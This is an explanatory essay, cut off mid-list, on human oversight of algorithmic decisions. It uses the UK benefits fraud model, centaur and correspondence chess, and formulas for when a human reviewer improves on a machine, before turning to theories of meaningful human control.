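# Humans in the loop: decisions shared with machines, and whether human oversight can stay meaningful

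## Where people stand in a machine-assisted decision

Human-in-the-loop is the usual name for an arrangement in which a machine prepares a decision and a person must act on it before it takes effect. Hospitals, banks, armies and welfare offices use such arrangements. For example, a program marks a patch on a mammogram or picks out a benefits claim that looks fraudulent, and a radiologist or caseworker decides what happens next. That person is the overseer, who is assigned to check the machine's outputs and has the power, at least on paper, to change or stop them. The term applies however much the overseer adds, whether a caseworker reads each file closely or clicks "approve" all afternoon.

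### One benefits claim, step by step

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people with little or no income. New claimants who cannot cover their bills before the first payment can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud among the requests. Its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes most of the process.

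People shape the decision before any claimant is involved. Officials chose to use a model in place of an older rule that every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before an advance. Analysts then trained it on the characteristics of past claims and the outcomes of past advance requests. When a new request arrives, the model uses the claim data to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. Somebody has to set a cut-off, and requests that score above it go to DWP staff for review, as the barristers' magazine Counsel explains. The advance is not paid until staff have dealt with the referral, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit* report on the tool. A caseworker looks through the available information and approves or declines the request. A claimant who is refused can appeal, which brings in another person, or ask again.

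DWP does not show caseworkers the score or tell them that a model picked the request, and it mixes in other requests chosen at random. The model's recommendation therefore reaches the caseworker only as a file in a queue. Most systems are more explicit. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes an employment service where an algorithm predicts, for example, a job seeker's chance of finding work within three months and recommends for or against a training course. An adviser then makes the final choice. The paper distinguishes prediction, recommendation and final treatment because the adviser adds useful knowledge about the person that the algorithm lacked, and possibly prejudice.

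The caseworker also reviews only some of the requests. DWP describes its "ultimate safeguard" as a human decision in every case. That is accurate for flagged requests, but DWP's fairness review of the same tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares the delay on those requests with the delay on requests "approved automatically". A caseworker can correct the model when it flags an honest claimant, but will usually not see a fraudulent request with a low score unless the random sample or another fraud check picks it up.

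Few requests end in a refusal. The head of DWP told MPs that staff had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, for a direct saving of less than £5 million, as reported in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, the model profiled about one million people in a single year. DWP withholds the number of referrals, so outsiders cannot work out the most useful figure, which is how often caseworkers review a flagged request and approve it.

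### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The loop in "human in the loop" is a feedback loop. In control engineering, a device compares what a system is doing with what it should be doing and uses the difference to correct it. Early aircraft were unstable without a pilot to close that loop. McRuer and Krendel (1957), in *Dynamic Response Of Human Operators*, looked for a mathematical description of the person at the controls. Ten years later, General Dynamics prepared a volume for NASA titled "Man in the Loop" (Smith, 1967, in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*). It treated the pilot as a component with a gain, a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and terms for anticipation and lag. Smith also covered a second method, seating a test subject in a mock-up while a computer simulated the vehicle, which is still what "human-in-the-loop simulation" means.

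Some of Smith's remarks still hold. Smith wrote that a pilot with command authority needs enough information to exercise judgment and a way to interrupt the automatic system. A pilot who may have to take over must already be monitoring, because adjusting to an unfamiliar control task can take 15 to 30 seconds, and an emergency may not last that long.

Machine learning borrowed the phrase "human in the loop" for people who put their knowledge into a model, for instance by labelling its training data, while weapons policy uses it to discuss who fires. In 2012 Human Rights Watch defined a human-on-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force under an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon as one that needs no human input. It also counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was too limited to matter. A 2013 follow-up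 paper by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, matched the on-the-loop category to the Pentagon's term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

Civilian policy in Europe settled on three terms, which appear together in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written for the European Commission:

- Human-in-the-loop: a decision takes effect only after a person has acted on it.
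- Human-on-the-loop: the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- Human-in-command: people keep control of the system as a whole, including when to use it and whether to use it at all.

The first two differ in what happens if the person falls asleep. The machine's action still goes ahead if the person is on the loop, but not if they are in it. DWP's caseworker is in the loop, and the officials who could switch the model off are in command. If the model refused advances by itself and a caseworker watching a screen could reverse the refusals, the caseworker would be on the loop.

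Writers disagree about whether someone who merely rubber-stamps a machine's decision counts as a human in the loop. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, include anyone, however ineffective, who is involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, including on-the-loop supervisors. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, hold that effective collaboration requires human input to be meaningful. The looser definition works better for judging evidence, because if only effective overseers count as being in the loop, oversight works by definition and there is nothing left to test. Oversight can instead be called "meaningful" when the overseer has the power, information, ability and motive to change a wrong decision, and "nominal" when it exists on paper but would not change one.

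Whether a person is in the loop depends on where somebody decides the loop runs, and better definitions will not fix that weakness in the vocabulary. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, lifts lost their human operators long ago if the task is moving the car up and down, but every passenger is an operator if the task includes choosing the floor. DiNapoli (2026), writing about military AI in *The End of the Loop*, goes further and argues that the concept suited simple linear systems and is no longer useful. That may be right for a network of interacting weapons and sensors, but the old terms still work well enough for a claim that passes from a score to a caseworker to an appeal.

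### Overseers, labellers and managers

Talk of a "human in the loop" draws attention to one person and one decision. Crootof and colleagues object that people are involved throughout these systems, choosing the data, framing the question and evaluating the results. Three of these roles are easy to confuse. An overseer acts on one case at a time. A labeller classifies the past cases used to train the model, and so affects all its later outputs without seeing them. A manager decides whether to use the system and for what purpose.

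Tschiatschek and colleagues analyze what happens when manager and overseer want different things. Their manager picks the algorithm A with the highest value of F(A) = g(A) + Σ wₘρₘ(A), where g is the main objective, each ρₘ is a social statistic the manager cares about, such as unemployment among women, and wₘ is its weight. If overseers can do as they please, the manager has no control over the result. Even when overseers may change only a small fraction of the recommendations, the paper proves that there are situations in which a manager who doesn't account for those changes picks the wrong algorithm. It suggests choosing the algorithm whose worst result, across everything the overseers might do, is the least bad. The proof doesn't show how common such situations are, but it does suggest that overseers are not purely a corrective, since they can also undo a policy that the manager had good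 reasons for.

One person can hold two of these positions. In its fairness review, DWP counts a referral as correct when the caseworker refuses payment, so the caseworker both oversees the individual request and provides the decision used to judge the model. If a caseworker refused every flagged request, all of those referrals would count as correct. Hiding the model's score from caseworkers and mixing in random requests makes this less likely, but doesn't prevent mistakes that caseworkers make independently of the model.

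### The jobs an overseer may have

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a lawmaker might want a person in the loop, and they do not consider the list complete. For six of these reasons, the person would have to do something that can go well or badly.

| Job | In the benefits case | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Clear honest claimants whom the model flagged | Fewer wrong decisions than without the review |
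| Providing a fallback | Take over, or stop the model, when it breaks down | The service survives the failure |
| Giving reasons | Explain a refusal | The claimant can understand and contest it |
| Protecting dignity | Deal with the claimant as a person | The claimant gets a hearing, whatever the result |
| Bearing responsibility | Answer for the decision | Blame lands on someone who could have decided otherwise |
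| Slowing the process | Hold the payment during the check | The delay prevents more harm than it causes |

The other three are serving as a sign that somebody has acted on the risk, keeping a human employed, and linking users to the system, as a clerk does when typing in a customer's answers. A person can do the first two just by being there.

Correcting errors involves several tasks. The machine may have a fact wrong. It may be right in general but wrong in a particular case, as when a treatment calculator assumes that a blood transfusion is available but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. Or it may reproduce a bias in its data, which is probably the hardest error for an overseer to see. AlgoSoc's *Designing a 'fair' human-in-the-loop* (2025) describes a 2025 workshop with case studies from health care and welfare. Participants noticed that both systems they discussed rested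 on the overseers' own biased intuitions, so the overseers were badly placed to spot the unfairness. These are impressions from a classroom exercise, but the worry applies to any model that learns from its overseers' past decisions.

DWP hides the model from its caseworkers to protect their judgment. This should help them correct errors, but it also means that they can explain why a request failed and not why the system singled it out. The reasons that claimants do get may also be poor. In *You reap what you code* (2023), the Child Poverty Action Group examined Universal Credit decisions in general and found notices that gave inadequate reasons and misstated appeal rights. Such notices can leave a claimant unable to challenge a refusal, even when the refusal is correct.

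Slowing the process also means that honest claimants whose flagged requests a caseworker approves wait a median of one day longer, according to DWP's figures. That delay would be minor for most people, but these claimants asked for an advance because they could not wait.

A bad arrangement harms the overseer most by making them answer for decisions they weren't equipped to make. Crootof and colleagues accept that an overseer with the power, information, judgment and time to decide can fairly be held responsible for the decision. Without those things, the overseer becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame and so protects the technology and the people who built or bought it. An organisation might be content with an overseer whose only function is to take the blame.

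### Reliance and the two baselines

Correcting errors is the easiest of these jobs to measure, and it can fail in two ways. Overreliance means following the machine when it is wrong, as when a caseworker refuses an honest claimant because the system flagged her. Underreliance means rejecting the machine when it is right, as when a caseworker approves a fraudulent claim that the system caught. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, contrasts overreliance with "hesitation to override flawed recommendations". This is a slip, since someone who hesitates to override a bad recommendation ends up following it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of weighing the evidence oneself, is distinct from overreliance but is one of its causes.

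Frequent agreement is no proof of overreliance. If the machine is right 95 times in 100, a perfect overseer agrees with it 95 times. What matters is how the agreement and disagreement fall, and two rates capture this: the catch rate, meaning the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and the false override rate, meaning the share of its right outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. Let the machine alone be right in a share *a* of cases, and call the two rates *c* and *f*. Accuracy after review is then

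a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c,

and review improves on the machine only if (1 − a)c is larger than af. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false override rate. An overseer who catches half the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the good outputs lifts accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. If the false override rate is 10%, accuracy drops to 86%, even though the overseer still catches half of everything the machine gets wrong. (This treats all errors as equally bad, which a hungry claimant might dispute.)

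The machine alone and the person alone are the two baselines for judging the accuracy of a person and machine working together. Comparison with the machine alone helps decide whether to keep the human overseer, while comparison with the person alone helps decide whether to introduce the machine. A result better than both is called complementarity. The combination can beat one baseline and lose to the other, so a claim that "human plus AI did better" is of little use unless it specifies the baseline.

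Real figures often don't fit either baseline neatly. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began seizing tax refunds and wages with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93% of those accusations wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. If the two groups of cases were alike, the reviewers removed many errors, but the figures don't show how investigators would have done without MIDAS. DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. Caseworkers make the final decision in both groups, so the comparison measures how well the model sorts requests but not what the caseworkers contribute.

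### Partner or safeguard

People who defend these arrangements describe the human in the loop, often in the same document, both as a collaborator whose judgment complements machine efficiency and as an ethical safeguard against unexamined decisions. Wagner and colleagues use both descriptions in one short editorial.

A person acting as a partner knows things the machine does not. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, has a separate term, "beside the loop", for a human who works in tandem with the system. This role rests on a claim of complementarity, so the pair has to do better than either the person or the machine alone. Crootof and colleagues think policymakers assume this far too readily. They call the mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding a person to a machine can combine the weaknesses of each and create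 new errors in the handover.

A person acting as a safeguard is there to stop harmful outputs before they reach anyone. EDPS defines oversight similarly, as a human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Catching serious errors and having the power to act on them matter more in this role than average accuracy. An overseer who intervenes too often can make decisions less accurate overall than the machine's own, yet still prevent the disaster the role was created to prevent. Someone who works well as the machine's partner may have learned to trust it in the cases where its rare mistakes do the most harm.

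## Theory of partnership: humans and machines as one deciding system

The idea of a person and a computer thinking together goes back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960). In 1957 Licklider logged what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking for papers, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements to a common scale. Once he spent several hours making six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that one person observing himself was an inadequate sample. In the partnership he proposed, the computer does this preparatory work. People set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and they step in when something happens that was too unlikely for anyone to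 have written a program for it.

In some large control systems of the 1950s, the operators mainly did whatever engineers had failed to automate. Licklider described them as "there more to help than to be helped", and he considered such systems failed attempts at full automation rather than partnerships. A caseworker who sees only what a fraud model sends her is probably closer to these operators than to symbiosis. Licklider also expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably come to dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that people would have 15 years of partnership, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

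### What the human part contributes

Licklider gave the person the leading role. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who made more than 100 flights as a cockpit observer, instead treated the whole cockpit as one system. An airliner slowing to land has to extend panels on its wings at the right speeds or it may stall, and those speeds depend on its weight. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) follows this task in a mid-sized jet. One pilot reads the weight off a panel, opens a booklet at the card for that weight, props it where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides small markers to those speeds around the edge of a dial. Twenty minutes later, the pilots can watch the needle approach a marker instead of having to recall a number.

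Hutchins argues that the memory belongs to the cockpit, and that the markers don't improve the pilots' own memory. The pilots interpret the markers, carry information from one form to another and compare the copies. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh argue more generally that an element belongs to a cognitive process because of what it does in that process, regardless of where it is. On this view, asking whether the whole arrangement would expose a wrong number is more useful than asking whether a reviewer is attentive. However, Hutchins described a procedure that crews nearly always complete, and he didn't measure how often its checks catch mistakes.

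Researchers in collective intelligence study when a group does better than its best member. Thomas Malone of MIT, one of the field's founders, divides the work much as Licklider did, with machines bringing specialised intelligence and people bringing general intelligence and whatever else the machines lack. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, point out that the findings on human groups are hard to extend to machines. Human teams do better when their members differ moderately and talk openly, which lets them discover who is good at what, but a neural network differs sharply from its human partner and usually can't explain its output. The person's most valuable contribution may then be knowing when to trust which member of the team, which is a separate skill from being good at the task.

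More recent work on hybrid intelligence leaves open what part the human plays. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, notes that "hybrid" can mean a single program that combines two methods with no person involved, people and programs that keep separate roles, or people and programs so closely integrated that they share one point of decision. In the last case, who does what and who has authority are part of the design. Even in chess, which has a clear score, there is much more theory about such partnerships than measurement. Of the survey's 19 groups of studies on hybrid systems, seven measured whether person and machine did well together, and none of the 28 groups that involved language models did.

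### Chess with an engine as partner

Chess has a long public record of what happens to a partnership as the machine improves. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls beating 32 chess computers at the same time in 1985. He lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and by 2010 a $50 home program could crush most grandmasters. In between, he proposed that people and computers play as partners, and some of the world's best players tried it in León, Spain, from 1998 to 2002.

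In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Kasparov's account of it (reproduced in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, 2010) became the standard story about human-machine teams. Such teams beat even the strongest computers playing alone, and the winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines, and concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one. People have since applied this conclusion to whole economies, though a single tournament is weak evidence for it.

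The record from the following years is better evidence than the story, but it is less clear. Organisers held eight large freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and Shoresh and Loewenstein report that a "centaur", as people call these teams, consistently came first, although the programs were already stronger than any human. Regan, in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compared 850 performances from those events with about as many by computers alone in the same period, using a later and stronger engine to rate the moves. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the engine's top-rated move. When performances were ranked by average size of error, freestyle players produced just under half of the best ones. How much better the teams played therefore depends on the measure.

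It is also unclear how much of their advantage came from human chess judgment. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the person usually decided which program to follow when several disagreed. This could still win in 2014, when a team led by Anson Williams finished first of 30 entrants, one point ahead (Nickel, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Entrants in that event could also let an engine play by itself. By 2024 a program was choosing between the engines.

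Kasparov noticed the human role changing from partner to overseer. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) summarises a later book in which he describes people moving from strategy to "quality control", checking that the computer's moves served a broader plan.

Correspondence chess took this furthest, because players have days to think about each move and the rules allow engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world championship, describes the decline. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with a score of +12 (wins minus losses). Edwards won his with +2, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Some years earlier he could still win by research. In one game, an opening book recommended a line that engines of the time rated highly because it won a pawn, but the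 resulting endgame was a dead draw. Edwards chose an alternative that led to a win too far ahead for the engines to calculate. Against the newer neural-network engines, he thought the main hope left was slow manoeuvring in blocked positions. He tried this in the world final and drew after 119 moves. His plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules of chess.

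Of the 136 games in the next final, 126 were drawn, and the other ten were wins only because one of the players, a former world champion, had died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten people shared the title. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the following final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports that around 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn and describes a trial of a scoring system that ranks some draws above others.

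These draws don't prove that the human adds nothing. Both players have engines, so a draw shows only that neither person could add more than the other, and perfect chess may be a draw. A direct test would set human-engine teams against the same engines playing alone on the same hardware. Still, players have days to look for errors in the engines' moves, and if they could regularly find them, some would be winning, which they are not.

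How far this carries beyond chess is disputed. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin relays the writer Gwern's argument that the human in such a team soon becomes only a liability. A commenter objected that games with limited options and full information can't be generalised so easily to everything people do. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had generalised in just this way when they liked the lesson. Both points seem partly right. A caseworker may know something about a claimant that never reached the file, whereas a chess player has no private knowledge of the position. But in both settings, the less often the machine is wrong, the more likely it is that a human correction will introduce an error.

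### When a reviewer helps

As the formula for accuracy after review implies, a reviewer with catch rate *c* and false override rate *f* improves on a machine that is right in a share *a* of cases only if (1 − a)c is larger than af. Written as a ratio, the condition is

c/f > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is right: 9 to 1 at 90% accuracy and 99 to 1 at 99%. The left-hand side measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. A reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the right outputs has a ratio of 10, which is just above the 9 needed for the first machine and far below the 99 needed for the second.

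| Machine alone | After this review | Highest false override rate at which catching half the errors still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 92.75% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 94.55% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 94.96% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. In 1,000 decisions by the 90% machine, she fixes 50 errors and introduces 45. In 1,000 decisions by the 99% machine, she fixes five of the ten errors and spoils about 50 good decisions, so roughly ten out of every eleven changes she makes are mistakes. The same effect occurs in screening for a rare disease, where most of the positive results from a decent test are false alarms. Even a reviewer who caught every error of the 99% machine would add more errors than she removed if she wrongly changed more than about 1% of its right outputs.

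A sensible reviewer would override a better machine less often. That lowers both *f* and *c*, and the ratio improves only if she can tell her strong objections from her weak ones. Private knowledge helps a great deal. Someone who overrides a treatment recommendation only when she knows the patient is allergic to the drug might have a tiny false override rate and still be useful next to a very accurate machine.

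Accuracy treats all errors alike, and few organisations would. Let *K* be the cost of a machine error that nobody corrects, *J* the cost of a false override and *r* the cost of reviewing one case, including the delay. Review is then worth doing if

(1 − a)cK > afJ + r.

If the review itself uses no resources, this becomes c/f > [a/(1 − a)] × [J/K]. With the 99% machine and the same reviewer, an uncorrected error must do about ten times as much harm as a false override for review to be worthwhile. That could easily be true where the machine's error kills someone and the false override means a second scan, but it is less likely where both errors are wrong payments.

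The harms from an uncorrected error and a false override also depend on what the machine proposes. If a benefits model proposes a refusal, an uncorrected error leaves an honest claimant without money, and a false override pays a fraudster. If it proposes a payment, these harms are reversed. An agency that minds wrongful refusals more than wrongful payments should therefore have people check more of the proposed refusals.

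The relevant *a* can also differ between those two groups. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a model flags 80 of them along with 80 honest ones. With 20 frauds missed and 80 honest claims wrongly flagged, the model is 99% accurate, but only half of its flags are right. If the reviewer in the table checks all 10,000 claims, accuracy drops to 94.55%. If she checks only the 160 flagged ones, she clears 40 honest claimants, lets through four fraudsters, and never sees the 20 frauds that the model missed, so accuracy rises to 99.36%. Overall model accuracy is therefore not enough to determine whether human review is worthwhile, because the answer also depends on which cases the person reviews.

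### Errors that person and machine share

So far *c* has been fixed, but it depends on how much the person's mistakes overlap with the machine's. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the person working alone would correctly decide 90% of the cases the machine gets wrong, and if she always knew which answer to trust, the pair could reach 99%. Now suppose both struggle with the same cases, such as badly completed forms, and she would correctly decide only 40% of the cases the machine gets wrong. Her catch rate then can't go much above 40% however carefully she works, and the pair could reach at most 94%. Her false override rate may also fall, since the two now agree more often on the easy cases. Shared errors therefore limit how much review can help, but they don't always make it harmful.

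In a cockpit, both pilots set their speed markers from the same card, so they can share an error. If one of them opened the booklet at the wrong weight, the two dials would agree and both would be wrong. Comparing the dials would not reveal the mistake, but either pilot could catch it by checking the weight printed on the card against the nearby fuel panel. Hutchins calls the system "surprisingly redundant", but a second check is much more useful when it draws on a different source.

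The same problem arises when a model learns from its reviewers' past decisions, or when a reviewer reads only the file that the model used. Showing a reviewer the machine's answer first can also create shared errors, because the answer may sway her judgment. An organisation that wants reviewers to catch more errors might therefore do better to give them different information from the model's than to ask them to try harder.

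### Deferring instead of reviewing

Under deferral, the machine decides some cases and hands the others to a person, who decides them in its place. Let m(x) be the probability that the machine gets case *x* right and h(x) the probability that the person does. If all errors cost the same, the rule is to hand over the case when

h(x) − m(x) > k,

where *k* is the cost of the person's time as a fraction of the cost of an error. If the errors differ in cost, the rule compares expected losses instead. The person needn't be better overall. She only has to be better on some cases that the rule can recognise beforehand. Researchers have tried this division of labour with mammograms, where the machine handles the clear cases and radiologists read the rest.

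Many simple systems use only m(x) and hand over the cases where the machine's confidence is low. This assumes that the person does better on those cases, but confidence may be low because the case is hard for everyone. A proper rule needs an estimate of h(x) for this kind of case, for the people who will do the work, at the workload they will have. Making that estimate requires cases that people decided without help and whose true answers later became known. Welfare offices may have few of these, since an agency that refuses a claim often never learns whether the claim was honest.

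If designers overestimate how accurate people are, handing cases to them can reduce the number of right decisions. Suppose the machine is right on 70% of a difficult group of cases, and the designers assume 85% for the caseworkers because that is their record on ordinary claims. The designers would expect handing over 1,000 of these cases to add 150 right decisions. If the caseworkers are actually right on 60% of them, it loses 100. Underestimating the caseworkers is harder to discover, because the cases never reach them and no new data arrive to correct the estimate. Sending them a random sample of the machine's cases would fix this, though it would take some of their time.

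An error in m(x), by contrast, can leave the machine confident in a wrong answer. It then keeps the case and no human reviews it, so the catch rate for such errors is zero. Deferral therefore suits situations where a confident mistake does little harm or someone can reverse it later.

An experiment by Shoresh and Loewenstein shows how hard the choice can be. They paired two chess programs, neither of which searched ahead. One, Maia, imitates a strong amateur, and the other, Leela, learned only by playing against itself. The team played any move the two programs agreed on, and when they disagreed, a "manager" picked one of their two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half.

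Maia and Leela, two partners of similar strength, scored 40% and 35% of the available points when each played alone. A strong engine acting as manager brought the team to 48%. A much stronger manager raised that only to about 50%, although it would have scored 94% playing by itself. This was probably because it picked moves that it could have followed up brilliantly but its weaker players could not. A manager that never saw the proposed moves, and had learned only from the results of earlier disagreements, brought the team to 54%, so knowing the partners mattered more than knowing chess.

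The gains shrank as Leela got stronger. Both managers still helped after the first increase in strength, which put Leela ahead of its partner, but in the most unequal teams neither beat Leela alone. An "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game, including the opponent's replies, still found moves where the weaker, human-like player was worth following, but no realistic manager could identify them. Both partners were programs, and a real person might signal doubt in ways that would make the manager's job easier.

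### When to couple a person with an algorithm

The philosopher John Zerilli and co-authors (2019) describe what they call the control problem, in which people who supervise a reliable but imperfect system become complacent. Decades of research on pilots, drivers and plant operators suggest that experience and training do little to prevent this. People stay alert when a system is obviously unreliable, so the danger is greater with one that works nearly all the time.

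For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and co-authors conclude that an algorithm should generally not take over from a person unless it is significantly better than a human at that task. If no such algorithm exists for the whole decision, they recommend breaking the decision into parts. Machines take the parts they handle almost perfectly, people take the parts that need skills such as communication or empathy, and neither interferes with the other. Control can pass back and forth only where the two are about equally good. They allow an exception for plainly imperfect tools, such as those that predict reoffending, when the tool uses information that the person lacks. The person then has to stay involved in the whole decision and treat the tool somewhat like an expert witness.

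Their model case is New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which handled about 2 million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. Under a process planned for 2018, software would check that a claim was complete and try to classify the accident. A statistical model would then estimate how likely the claim was to deserve acceptance. The software would automatically accept claims that scored above a threshold and pass the rest to a second model, which would accept the simple ones and send the complex ones to staff. The software could never decline a claim. This process defers to staff without estimating how well they decide, which is tolerable because the software's only possible error is to pay someone it shouldn't.

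In terms of the formula, Zerilli and co-authors add that *c* falls as *a* rises. This strengthens the case against relying on review, because a reviewer must perform better to improve on a better machine, yet she catches a smaller share of its errors. But complacency also lowers *f*. A reviewer who approves everything has a catch rate and a false override rate of zero, so the result is exactly as accurate as the machine. With a 99% accurate machine, she does better than the diligent reviewer in the table, who lowers accuracy to 94.55%. Complacency is harmful where uncorrected errors do far more harm than false overrides, or where an organisation has released a worse machine because it was counting on the reviewer.

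Their paper lists using a less reliable machine as one way to avoid complacency, but by the same arithmetic this seems to make the final decisions less accurate. Suppose an inattentive reviewer of a machine that is right 95% of the time catches 20% of its errors and wrongly changes 1% of its right outputs. About 95% of the final decisions are then right. Now suppose the machine is right only 85% of the time, and the reviewer becomes so much more attentive that she catches 70% of its errors while wrongly changing 5% of its right outputs. About 91% of the final decisions are then right. She would have to catch more than 95% of the errors to match the first result. The exception for imperfect tools makes sense when the alternative is no tool, but it is a poor reason to choose a worse tool over a better one.

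The weakest step is treating "better than human" as nearly the same as "near perfect". The software they see as arguably approaching the standard includes a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of legal experts. The program was still wrong a quarter of the time. An expert who caught 30% of its errors and wrongly changed 5% of its correct predictions would raise accuracy from 75% to almost 79%, despite being much less accurate than the program when working alone. The decision to keep a reviewer should therefore depend on whether the person can improve on the machine's decisions, not on which of them is more accurate alone.

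As machines improve, the answer to the second question will more often be no, at least where the person has no information that the machine lacks. Correspondence chess seems to have reached that point. The advice to divide the work holds up better, since it doesn't depend on anyone catching rare errors. But under that arrangement no one checks the machine's individual decisions, so whoever divides the work needs good evidence of how often the machine is wrong on its share, and has to gather that evidence again whenever the machine or the cases change.

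## Theory of oversight: what makes it meaningful and not nominal

The formula for review describes an overseer only by her catch rate and false override rate, and doesn't explain what makes those rates good. Theories of oversight are meant to explain this by identifying what a person needs before she can reliably change a wrong decision.

At a hypothetical bank, a model approves most loan applications by itself, but a loan officer must confirm each refusal it proposes before the letter goes out. She confirms 200 a day, which gives her 2 minutes and 24 seconds per applicant in an eight-hour day without breaks.

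### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people thought that requiring an operator somewhere in the chain was too weak. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that an operator may have little information and time, and may be prone to automation bias.

The best-known philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may stay indoors despite seeing an excellent reason to go out and help a stranger, so the process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may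 respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own. The paper applies both tests to whole systems of people and machines.

Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would have been different if those had been different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

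Suppose the bank wants to refuse loans to people who can't repay, and the model recommends refusing a woman whose income fell because she is on parental leave. She returns to full pay next month. If the loan officer would notice this and grant the loan, the arrangement as a whole tracks the bank's reason, even though the model doesn't. If the officer would confirm the refusal regardless, the arrangement doesn't track that reason, however often the model is right. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control in this sense depends less on cause and effect than on whether behaviour varies with the controller's reasons.

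The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be in no state to drive safely, but he is responsible because he chose to start drinking.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the bank's developers know the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants, but regard every refusal as the officer's decision. The officer accepts that responsibility, but believes the model handles the self-employed well. Tracing fails because nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. A manager who had both would satisfy the condition, even without reviewing any applications.

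Meaningful control doesn't require a person to decide each case, and it doesn't guarantee good decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon, which is why the commander is culpable. By the same reasoning, a bank that deliberately used its model to turn away people from poor districts would have meaningful control over the model.

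The account leaves open whose reasons count. The bank, the regulator and the applicant want different things, and the officer may have her own views. Tschiatschek and colleagues showed that an overseer's changes can defeat a manager's policy, and the system might then track the overseer's reasons instead of the manager's. "Understanding" is also vague. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether it requires expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only knowledge of how the system typically behaves. The framework is deliberately flexible here, but a bank could exploit that by giving its officer half a day's training and declaring that she understands the model.

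### Four conditions, removed one at a time

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the overseer instead of the whole system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has four things:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
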